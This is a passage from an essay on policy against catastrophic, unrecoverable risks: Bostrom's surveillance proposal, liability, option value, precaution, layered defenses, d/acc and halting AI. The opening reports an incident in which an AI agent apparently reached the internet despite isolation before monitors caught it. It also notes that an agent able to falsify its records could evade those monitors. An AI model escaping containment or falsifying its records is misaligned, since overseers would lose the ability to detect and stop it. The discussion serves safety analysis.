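The response was much faster this time. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), monitors noticed the agent within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. It then halted the training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. In about two months, OpenAI had learned enough from a bounded incident to cut the time to detection from a week or more to 15 minutes.

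OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that isolation alone had failed to contain highly capable models, so OpenAI now monitors most uses of them. The company trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has groups of its strongest models test the barriers. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

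OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞. That would have saved little time in September, when most of the delay came before anyone stopped the run. The system now stops the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which is a more useful change. This still depends on the monitors noticing the access, which an agent that could falsify its records might prevent.

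In September OpenAI had also proposed a way to rely less on incidents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should write a structured, evidence-based case for safety before they continue training an advanced model with trial-and-error methods. Such a case resembles the physicists' report on the atmosphere, but its evidence is weaker. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make these cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. More of the total risk would therefore come from the chance that the argument itself is wrong.

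Whether the world has acted on the warning depends on what people think it revealed. OpenAI has made substantial repairs to its weak isolation, but the response has been small if the problem was the building of ever more capable systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging some of their work but not stopping. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon, and its halt order works only on computers that it controls.

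## The argument from unrecoverable harm to preventive control

Near misses, calculations and warning shots can all fail to reveal a final danger in time. Some writers conclude that governments must control dangerous capabilities, or the people who might misuse them, before the first attack. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some attacks would do unrecoverable harm.
2. People could not use such an attack to improve their defenses afterward.
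3. They must therefore prevent the first one.
4. Only control over capabilities or people can prevent it reliably.
5. That control costs less than the risk it removes.

If all five claims are true, governments should impose the control. But someone can agree that the first attack must never happen and still deny that control is the way to stop it, perhaps because they think vaccines would protect people better than police would. The step from harm to prevention and the step from prevention to control need separate evidence.

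### Is there anything to prevent?

One objection to step 1 is that no weapon exists that would let one person end civilization, and that hardly anyone would want to use one. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an online essay about Bostrom's 2019 paper, makes the second point. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily easier to destroy.

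Bostrom's paper estimates that halving the number of people motivated to commit mass destruction would cut the risk by 5 to 10 percent. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit it whatever the punishment, which today would be more than 8,300 people. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require before civilization fell. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If 10,000 people were willing to attack, any weapon that required between 1 and 10,000 attackers would be dangerous, a range of four orders of magnitude. With 5,000 willing attackers, the range would shrink to 3.7 orders of magnitude, which would cut the risk by about 7.5 percent.

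This calculation assumes that someone will invent such a weapon, so it does not answer Hanson. It is safer to read step 1 as claiming a real chance of unrecoverable harm. The size of that chance matters a great deal in step 5.

One objection to step 2 is that smaller incidents may come first and teach the same lesson. That could happen, but nobody can count on it, and people have failed to act on clear warnings before.

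The word "must" in step 3 is also open to objection. No policy can reduce the risk to zero, and a duty to prevent something no matter what else is sacrificed could justify almost anything. A more defensible version is that people should make the first attack very unlikely, since even a small chance per attempt adds up over many attempts. This version leaves open, until step 5, how much people should give up to do so.

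### Making people pay afterward

The mildest form of prevention leaves people free to act and makes them pay for any harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell explained when this works better than safety rules set in advance. Companies usually know more than a regulator about their own risks, and courts get involved only when somebody suffers harm. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that could escape the suit or couldn't pay the damages.

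For example, a company with $10 million in assets might have a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, which averages $10 million a year. Because the company can lose only what it owns, its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year. It will therefore refuse to spend $1 million a year on a precaution that removes the danger, even though this would prevent ten times as much damage on average. If the company had $2 billion in assets, the threat of a lawsuit would persuade it to pay for the precaution.

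Governments can make companies buy insurance, and an insurer that might have to pay $1 billion will inspect their factories. But no insurer could pay for the loss of civilization, and a court to order payment might not exist either. Liability also does not deter an attacker who expects to die.

As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. Companies would then have a reason to avoid disasters for which nobody could ever sue them. This works only if small accidents of the same kind happen first, or companies at least expect them to.

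Shavell's argument supports setting safety rules in advance when the possible harm is too large for anyone to pay for, but it does not support giving one authority a monopoly over a technology. He thought liability and regulation often work best together, partly because a regulator who knows little about a danger may set the wrong rule.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom reaches much stronger control by rejecting the alternatives. Ending all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. Governments could slow particular lines of research, which he favors, but if they suppress a dangerous discovery, someone else may make it again. Punishment does not deter people who want to destroy everything. Restricting materials works if they are rare, but not if the weapon needs only things found in every kitchen.

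Bostrom concludes that, to protect against a weapon almost anyone could make and use, states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. He calls this preventive policing and illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

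A single country that refused to take part could shelter someone who released a deadly germ. States might also use such weapons against one another, which policing their own citizens would not prevent. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to make every state comply. He writes that a single dominant superpower could, in theory, fill this role.

He also argues that waiting for the danger to appear may be too slow. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next, but a surveillance system would take many years to build. Governments could build the system early and keep most of it switched off.

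Bostrom says that this argument is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that he has not weighed it against all the reasons against them. Many readers nevertheless take it as a recommendation of those measures.

A serious objection to step 4 is that policing might not be reliable enough either. If 8,300 people each tried to use a weapon that could end civilization, and the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, about eight would succeed. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping everyone, the police could miss no more than about one attacker in 800,000.

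False alarms would also be common. A program that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would flag 830,000 people worldwide, or 100 for every real attacker. Most of them might only have to answer an officer's questions. But Bostrom expects that after several great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for each real plotter.

A government that can stop an attack must also choose to use its power for that purpose. Rulers with a recording of every conversation might be more interested in their political opponents than in lone biologists who could plan an attack.

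Another objection is that vaccines, masks or better drugs could make preventive policing unnecessary. Defenders of Bostrom answer that he is discussing weapons that devastate civilization by default, so he has already assumed that such measures fail. This is a fair reading of his argument, but it leaves open whether any real weapon fits that description. A germ that fits it when good masks don't exist might no longer fit it ten years later, once they do.

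*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* gives a reason to expect defenses to fail. An attacker can release two germs at once, while defenders have to be ready for every combination. Monitoring and antibiotics that work against ordinary outbreaks might also do little against mirror bacteria. The essay concludes that one cheap weapon that can't be defended against is enough to defeat a strategy of defense. A strategy of control could also fail if the authorities overlook a single weapon.

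### Halting AI development

Controlling a capability can be less intrusive than watching everyone if the capability depends on something scarce. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply this idea to AI. They think that companies are on course to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it, and that this would probably cause human extinction. Training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialized chips, so governments could monitor the chips instead of the public.

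Under their plan, governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Later they would use it to impose a "Halt", a global ban on developing and deploying the most advanced systems. The ban would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades.

Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development everywhere. Under a Light-Touch approach, companies carry on much as they do now. Under a Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back because rivals would attack their projects. The table gives their ratings of the risk in each case.

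| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Bad lock-in means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable world dictatorship. Barnett and Scher rate this risk as medium even for the plan they prefer, the same rating they give the Light-Touch approach. The ratings are their own judgments, and someone who expects researchers to learn how to control superintelligence in time would give different ratings in the first column.

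They acknowledge that a Halt would be hard to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI. They also say it is not a complete strategy, because people would still have to decide when and how to end it. The Off Switch is easier to defend on its own, because even a government that doubts AI will escape control might want to be able to stop it, for example if terrorists began using it to make weapons.

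The advantage of controlling chips may weaken over time. The essay on offense-dominant weapons points out that better methods quickly reduce the cost of training an AI system, so enforcement becomes more invasive and less effective the longer governments wait. This is a reason to start early, but it is also a problem for a Halt that lasts decades. If researchers kept finding cheaper methods, inspectors might begin with a few hundred data centers and end up searching offices and homes. The ban would also have to cover research on those methods, which is harder to observe than a data center.

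### The value of waiting

Step 5 compares costs, and economists have a theory of when delay is worthwhile. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that someone might develop. A developer who leaves an ancient forest standing can still cut it down next year, but one who cuts it down cannot quickly restore it. If people may learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping it has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD describes this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists even for someone who is not averse to risk.

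The same reasoning applies to releasing a technology. In an invented example with two periods, a technology earns 10 per period if it is safe and does 1,000 in harm if it is not. There is a probability p that it is harmful, and research will settle the question by the second period. The expected values are

release now = 20 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

wait = 10 × (1 − p).

A decision maker who waits gives up the first period's earnings but never releases a harmful technology.

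| Chance of harm | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 14.9 | 9.95 |

Waiting is slightly better at 1 percent, immediate release is much better at 0.5 percent, and the two are equal at about 0.99 percent. The theory therefore favors delay only above a threshold, which depends on the size of the harm and on what people lose by waiting.

This result depends on the research, because without it, releasing the technology in the second period would be worth 9.9 − 10, or −0.1, and a decision maker who had waited would do best never to release it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities that people can confuse here. The quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has waited, here 9.9. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the net value of waiting with learning, here only 0.1. Using the first in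 place of the second would overstate the case for delay by a factor of 99.

Slow or unreliable research also weakens the case for waiting. If research caught only 90 percent of harmful technologies and the chance of harm were 1 percent, waiting would be worth 8.9, less than immediate release. If research took two periods and the technology could earn for three, waiting would be worth 9.9 and immediate release 19.7.

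These numbers change when the harm is irreversible. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* observes that people could use a technology such as molecular nanotechnology for billions of years if it worked, so they lose little by developing it slowly. If it went wrong, the harm might also last indefinitely. Raising the harm in the example from 1,000 to 1 million lowers the break-even probability to about 1 in 100,000. Expected values alone can therefore justify great caution, without a special precautionary rule.

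The example supports delaying a release, but it doesn't show who should enforce the delay. The case for delay also depends on nobody else releasing the technology in the meantime. If a rival would release it anyway, a careful company that waits gives up its earnings without removing the danger. This is the strongest reason to move from individual caution to rules that bind everyone.

### Precaution against the worst case

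Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, and there may be no good basis for estimating them for a weapon that nobody has built. Precautionary principles are meant to guide decisions without probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) criticizes their usual slogan, "better safe than sorry", for leading "in no direction at all". If people must avoid every action that might cause harm, they can neither permit a new drug nor ban it, because patients may die either way.

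Sunstein later defended a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), which recommends precautions against the worst case when it would be catastrophic. One reason is that people occasionally underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Another is that politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but bring benefits only much later. A third is that people sometimes do not know the probabilities.

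*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) examines this last situation, which is named after the economist Frank Knight. A natural response is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble looks much better.

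Gardiner borrowed his conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls. The probabilities must be unknown, the worst outcome must be unacceptable, and the decision maker must care little about what they give up by making the safer choice. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

Most real disputes don't meet the condition that people care little about the gains. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing enormous improvements in wealth, health and safety. In one of his examples, a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin rules it out, which seems foolish when the possible loss is so small. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities.

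A society may also face many such dangers. If it faced 1,000, and eliminating each cost 0.1 percent of its income, eliminating them all would cost its entire income.

Sunstein still takes the rule more seriously than many economists do, who object that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would follow it. He answers that this objection assumes probabilities that people don't have. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation. Officials who don't know the exact chance of a disaster can often still give a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. In the release example, that range would justify waiting, because all of it is above the break-even point.

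Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a stricter rule for actions that risk ruin, meaning the total and irreversible failure of a system. They argue that if an action might severely harm public health or the environment everywhere, its supporters must show with near certainty that it is safe, because small risks of ruin, repeated often enough, inevitably add up to disaster. They limit this rule to harm that can spread worldwide, so they oppose genetically modified crops but consider nuclear power a more limited danger that people understand better.

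Their distinction between local and global harm is close to the one between bounded and unbounded harm, and it keeps the rule from forbidding everything. But the rule works only if people judge correctly which harms can spread. The Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, describes a feared chain of events in which modified genes enter other crops, farmers everywhere plant the same variety, and a disease wipes it out. The lab objects that this ignores basic biological constraints. Sunstein, writing ten years later, considers genetically modified crops a badly outdated example of a danger that calls for maximin.

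A related web page by the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), where some of Taleb's co-authors worked, treats ruin as an infinite loss that no benefit can outweigh. If every option carries some risk of ruin, expected loss can't be used to rank them, because a 10 percent chance of an infinite loss and a one in a billion chance of one both have an infinite expected loss. People would have to compare the chances of ruin directly, or treat ruin as a very large but finite loss.

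### Very small probabilities

A large enough loss can make even a tiny probability seem decisive. Bostrom estimated that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives of normal length. If all of them count fully, an action that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average. Someone could then justify almost any restriction by inventing a way it might prevent extinction.

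Bostrom described the underlying problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with an enormous reward. However small a nonzero probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

The best reply is that the case for prevention usually rests on much larger numbers. Ord's estimate of one in six for this century may be wrong, but even a 1 percent risk would be too large to ignore. No one can estimate a probability as small as one in a trillion well enough to act on it. A surveillance system meant to remove such a small risk might also have a one in a trillion chance of causing extinction in some unexpected way, and without evidence we have no reason to think this chance is smaller than the one it removes.

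Another response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. Gardiner's demand for realistic threats works like this, although, as Sunstein notes, calling a threat unrealistic already involves a judgment about its probability. Whether a risk falls below the cutoff also depends on how people divide up the risks. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, a regulator would ignore a laboratory that had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a final pandemic. If 1,000 laboratories each carried that risk independently, the combined risk would be about 1 percent. The cutoff should therefore apply to the combined risk from everything a policy permits.

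This objection seriously weakens arguments that start from a merely imaginable disaster, but it does much less to weaken the case against a specific germ that biologists have studied and consider feasible.

### Control that nobody can end

The harder question in step 5 is whether Bostrom's surveillance system could itself do unrecoverable harm. Its cost is a smaller obstacle. If the system cost 1 percent of world output each year, and a final attack would destroy only 100 years of output, the system would pay for itself by reducing the yearly risk of such an attack by 1 in 10,000.

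Bostrom acknowledges that preventive control could itself cause unrecoverable harm. Surveillance could help a dictator defeat any rebellion. If a hostile group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try a better system. Even if officials switched on a network of cameras only with a warrant, the network would be difficult to dismantle, and the next ruler could abuse it.

Past tyrannies often ended because other countries existed. In 1979 the Vietnamese army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, and Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet and Chinese leaders also lost faith in their own systems partly because they could see richer and freer countries. A world government would have no neighbors to invade it, and its leaders would have no richer or freer countries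 to compare it with.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* gives a reason to worry less about concentrated power. It supposes that the United States and China control all superintelligence, and that AI makes goods so cheap that a few generous leaders could give everyone an excellent life. Less generous leaders could not stop them, because each side would hold weapons that the other feared. A reader replied that many people want power over others more than they want to help them, and that nobody could leave a country that covered the world. The argument also requires that several leaders can threaten one another with devastating weapons, which is close to the danger that central control is supposed to remove.

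Finality therefore counts on both sides. Let a be the amount by which a system of control reduces the chance of a final attack, let t be the chance of permanent tyranny that it adds, and let v be how bad that tyranny would be compared with extinction. Leaving other costs aside, control is worthwhile only if

a > t × v.

If control reduced the risk of a final attack from 3 percent to 1 percent, a would be 2 percentage points. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction would then find control worthwhile if it raised the risk of tyranny by less than 4 percentage points. The limit would be 2 points for someone who thinks the two are equally bad. Nobody can measure either a or t well, so an advocate who demands caution about one cannot ignore the other.

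Bostrom replies that a carefully designed system, built in calm times, might even reduce the risk of tyranny by making a hastier and more brutal system unnecessary. He suggests requiring several independent groups to approve each use of the system. He also thinks some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. These points are reasonable, but they depend on the safeguards lasting even under rulers who want to remove them.

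The theory of waiting also applies to preventive control because, as the OECD notes, the costs of a policy can be irreversible. A government that can still learn whether a danger is real has a reason to avoid powers it could never give back. If the danger might arrive before the government finds out, temporary powers do less harm than permanent ones, provided they actually end.

Temporary security powers have a mixed record of expiring. After September 11, Congress gave American investigators new surveillance powers and set 16 of them to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the attacks.

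## Resilience, distributed defenses and partial controls

A society has options between waiting for the first attack and controlling everyone who might carry it out. It can limit the damage an attack would do, so that people could recover from one that would otherwise have been final. It can also restrict only a few dangerous steps, or restrict them only until better defenses are ready.

### Lowering the ceiling

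For a contagious germ, the damage ceiling depends heavily on R, the average number of people each carrier infects. When R is above 1, an outbreak grows until it runs short of people to infect. When R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and

total cases ≈ first cases / (1 − R).

The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out this way. Buildings filter their air, and pocket devices beep when they detect the virus. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when they hear the beep and stay home if they test positive. Buterin gives no figures for R, but suppose it starts at 3, clean air halves it, and masks and isolation then cut it by 40 percent. R falls to 0.9, and an attacker who infects 1,000 people causes about 10,000 cases in total.

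The germ is the same, but its harm is now bounded, because the maximum harm depends on how many people the attacker can infect directly rather than on how many people exist. It stays bounded only while people keep up the precautions. If masks and isolation reduced transmission by 30 percent instead of 40, R would be 1.05 and the outbreak would grow.

Preparation can also delay the point of no return. In the earlier example of a germ that spreads without symptoms, the number of carriers doubled every five days, and authorities who could contain at most 1,000 carriers had until day 50 to act. If stockpiled masks and trained staff let them contain 100,000, they have until day 83. Each tenfold increase in capacity adds about 17 days. But nobody in that example falls ill before day 100, so the extra time is useless without a way to find the germ in healthy people, such as searching sewage for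 unfamiliar genes.

The usual way to lower the ceiling for computer systems is to separate them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two US Federal Reserve System researchers, calculates the effect. If malware would otherwise reach 80 percent of a network, dividing the network into ten isolated parts limits one break-in to 8 percent. An attacker who breaks into all ten parts still reaches 80 percent. The parts therefore need separate passwords and suppliers, or one stolen password may open them all. Maersk's connected servers had a similar weakness when NotPetya struck.

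### Three layers of defense

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), sort the defenses against extinction into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending the species. (Most authors use "resilience" for withstanding harm of any size.) A danger causes extinction only if it gets through every layer, so its probability is

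p = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. If c is 10 percent, g is 20 percent and e is 5 percent, p is 0.1 percent.

Halving any one of the three probabilities halves p, but equal reductions in percentage points do not have equal effects. Taking five points off c halves p, while taking five points off g cuts it by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which probability they can halve the most times with their budget.

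That usually means paying for all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one of them soon run out. If the first halving in each layer costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion, a government that spends $7 billion on prevention alone gets three halvings, which cut p to 1/8 of its original value. The same $7 billion could instead buy two halvings in each of two layers and one in the third, which would cut p to 1/32. A government with only $1 billion can buy just one halving, so it can improve only one layer.

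One layer of defense is useless against some dangers. Nobody can keep the effects of a large asteroid impact from becoming global, so g is close to 1 and the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food.

The layers also reduce what preventive policing would have to achieve. With 8,300 would-be attackers and no other defense, police could miss only about one attacker in 800,000 to give a 99 percent chance that no attack succeeds. If response and resilience each stopped nine in ten of the attacks that reached them, and the attacks were independent, police could miss about one in 8,000. That miss rate is a hundred times higher, though still lower than any police force is likely to achieve.

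Estimates of g and e from past disasters may be badly wrong for a deliberate attack. Germs that travel only with their carriers tend to miss submarine crews and isolated peoples, which keeps e low. But an attacker who wants to kill everyone can look for the survivors. If that raised e from 5 to 50 percent, p would be ten times as high.

The formula also takes the three numbers as given, although work on one layer can change another, a limitation Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, travel restrictions slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. One disaster can also weaken the defenses against the next. In March 1977 a bomb at the airport on Gran Canaria killed nobody, but planes were diverted to the neighboring island of Tenerife. The airport there became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway, where two jumbo jets collided, killing 583 people.

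### Defensive acceleration

Buterin calls his program "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to develop technology faster, above all the kinds that make defense easier without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks these two aims support each other because free societies do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects constant fighting followed by rule by the strongest.

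He also doubts that a central authority would be safe. In his view, research funded by several governments may have caused the COVID pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spread through the air. Whatever the origin of COVID, a society that relies on one authority is exposed to that authority's mistakes, while many independent defenders are less likely to all make the same mistake.

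Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* describes two dangers. In one, cheap technology lets a few people destroy civilization. In the other, people set up a world government to stop them, and its failure or capture ruins everyone. To avoid both, it proposes a network of automated defenses run by many parties. The defenses would watch for attacks and watch one another, so that if one part went rogue, the rest could overpower it.

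The Foresight Institute's network of defenders would spread out the power to enforce but hardly reduce the surveillance. Nuclear tests are easy to monitor without intruding on anyone's private life, but a dangerous use of biotechnology may look like ordinary work in a small laboratory. The institute concedes that people should be "aghast" at how much surveillance the network would need. Because the defenders would be armed and suspicious of one another, a false alarm might also lead them to fight.

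Air filters and vaccines do not raise this problem, and they are useful even if no attack ever comes. But nobody knows in advance whether a good defense against a new weapon is possible, and a defense may help the attacker. A group that can make its own vaccine has less reason to fear the germ it releases, just as Stateground had less reason to hold back its biological weapons once Countryland had built its walls.

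### The dispute over nonproliferation

In May 2026 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should prepare society for dangerous AI rather than try to keep it out of people's hands, an approach they call nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons. Those treaties took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but they could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

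A government that still wanted to keep the ability from spreading would have to license models, then restrict open ones, and perhaps control what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan expect these demands to grow with each new technology. They also think relying on one barrier is brittle, because a cheaper way to train models could break it and leave no other defense ready.

Their evidence for resilience comes mainly from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far better than unaided people can. Defenders used these programs too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and software became safer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made the related argument that societies should reduce the harm from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent, because restricting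 it becomes less feasible as more developers appear.

One objection is that the computer security cases all involve recoverable harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that early worms gave attackers a temporary advantage and that teenagers could take major websites offline. Companies survived these attacks and fixed their software. A pathogen that gave attackers the same temporary advantage might kill everyone before defenses improved.

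Their proposals for biology partly meet this objection. Companies would screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments would track access to dangerous materials. These measures would block an attack before it happened, so they are preventive controls, whatever they are called. Unlike nonproliferation, they restrict the later steps of making a weapon rather than AI models. That is a good choice if every route to the weapon includes a step that someone can watch, but not if an attacker can get around the DNA companies as easily as the AI companies.

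A different criticism concerns how capable AI will become. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, doubts that defenses like those against phishing emails would work against AI much smarter than people. It compares the two threats to an ordinary criminal and a national intelligence service. It also recalls that in early 2020 some commentators dismissed a COVID pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. Still, it values imperfect controls while AI is close to human ability, because they provide more time.

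The two sides are partly arguing about different attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is about people who misuse AI, and its argument is strong where those people can do only bounded harm. The argument is much less reassuring about an AI that could overwhelm several defenses at once.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have done so little of what they recommend. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is not very good at, while a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. This explanation is fair, but it also counts against their plan, because the defenses can't protect anyone if they aren't built.

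### When detection moves the danger

Money spent on catching attackers can make the worst harm more likely. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for a simple model in which an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a detectable method that does reversible harm and an undetectable one that does irreversible harm. An example of the second method might be a program that sends out money the bank can never recover.

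Let D be the payoff of the detectable method, which falls as defenders spend more on detection, and let U be the payoff of the hidden one. Extra effort on either method brings less and less, at a rate set by a number α between 0 and 1. The attacker does best by giving the hidden method this share of the effort:

hidden share = 1 / (1 + (D/U)^(1/(1 − α))).

In the table, α is 1/2, U is 1, and better detection cuts D from 2 to 0.5. The harm from each method is its payoff times the square root of the effort spent on it.

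| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the hidden method | 20% | 80% |
| Reversible harm | 1.79 | 0.22 |
| Irreversible harm | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Total harm | 2.24 | 1.12 |

Detection halves the total harm but doubles the irreversible part. A bank should welcome this if it can absorb either kind of loss, but not if the irreversible harm could put it out of business.

In the model, only prevention built in beforehand reduces irreversible harm. Examples are setting a hard limit on the size of trades and never giving the AI agent a password. Such a measure removes some of the opportunities for attack and makes attacking less worthwhile. If it removes half the opportunities, attackers also halve their effort, and the yearly chance of an irreversible event falls to a quarter of what it was, for example from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Attackers who don't care about the size of the prize wouldn't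 reduce their effort, so the chance would fall only to 1 percent.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model fixes the attacker's total effort, so any effort that detection drives away from one method must go to the other. If effort had a constant cost per unit and the attacker could do less in total, better detection would leave effort on the hidden method unchanged, and the irreversible harm would not grow. The model also assumes that no monitoring can detect the hidden method and that the irreversible act is instantaneous. This last assumption depends partly on system design. For example, a bank that holds every large payment for a day gives its staff time to cancel it.

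Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, and by "irreversible" they mean an act that cannot be undone, which is far less severe than the end of civilization. The question of where attackers will go once the watched routes are closed still applies to larger dangers, and it matters to anyone with a security budget.

Their model also gives a reason for rules that bind every firm. A bank that gets hacked may infect others, but it counts only its own losses when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Each bank therefore spends too little, and the banks with the most connections underspend the most. Requiring a minimum level of spending corrects this without giving anyone the power to watch the whole population.

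### Restrictions that buy time

A restriction that cannot last may still help if people use the delay to prepare. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when the most advanced AI models show what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when models with the same ability become widely available. During that time, hospitals and power companies can improve their security, and governments can stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and develop drugs that work against many germs.

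The buffer ends because the cost of training a model with a given level of ability falls quickly. If a model that can help design a dangerous germ costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls tenfold each year, a group with $100,000 can afford one after three years. If the defenses take four years to build, people need one more year, which they could get by delaying the release of open models or by recognizing the danger a year earlier through tests of how much AI helps beginners.

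Toner objects to trying to stop the spread forever because falling costs would make enforcement more and more invasive, as they would under a long Halt. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that restricting access might help in the short run, so they disagree with supporters of temporary limits less than it seems.

Buterin came to a similar view after critics told him that superintelligence might arrive before his defenses were ready. His first choice is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a disaster, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that is not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorization each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies could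 not switch off one country's chips and spare another's.

This is much milder than a Halt that might last decades, and it doesn't apply to home computers. But it gives each of the three bodies the power to stop most of the world's AI computing by refusing to sign. Buterin also worries that governments exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks the military is the most likely source of an AI disaster.

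Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much more dangerous. She does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience with that kind of threat. If no defense is possible, a delay only postpones the attack, and people have to decide whether to keep extending the delay.

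### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the clearest case in which scientists asked for restraint on something that did not yet exist. Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

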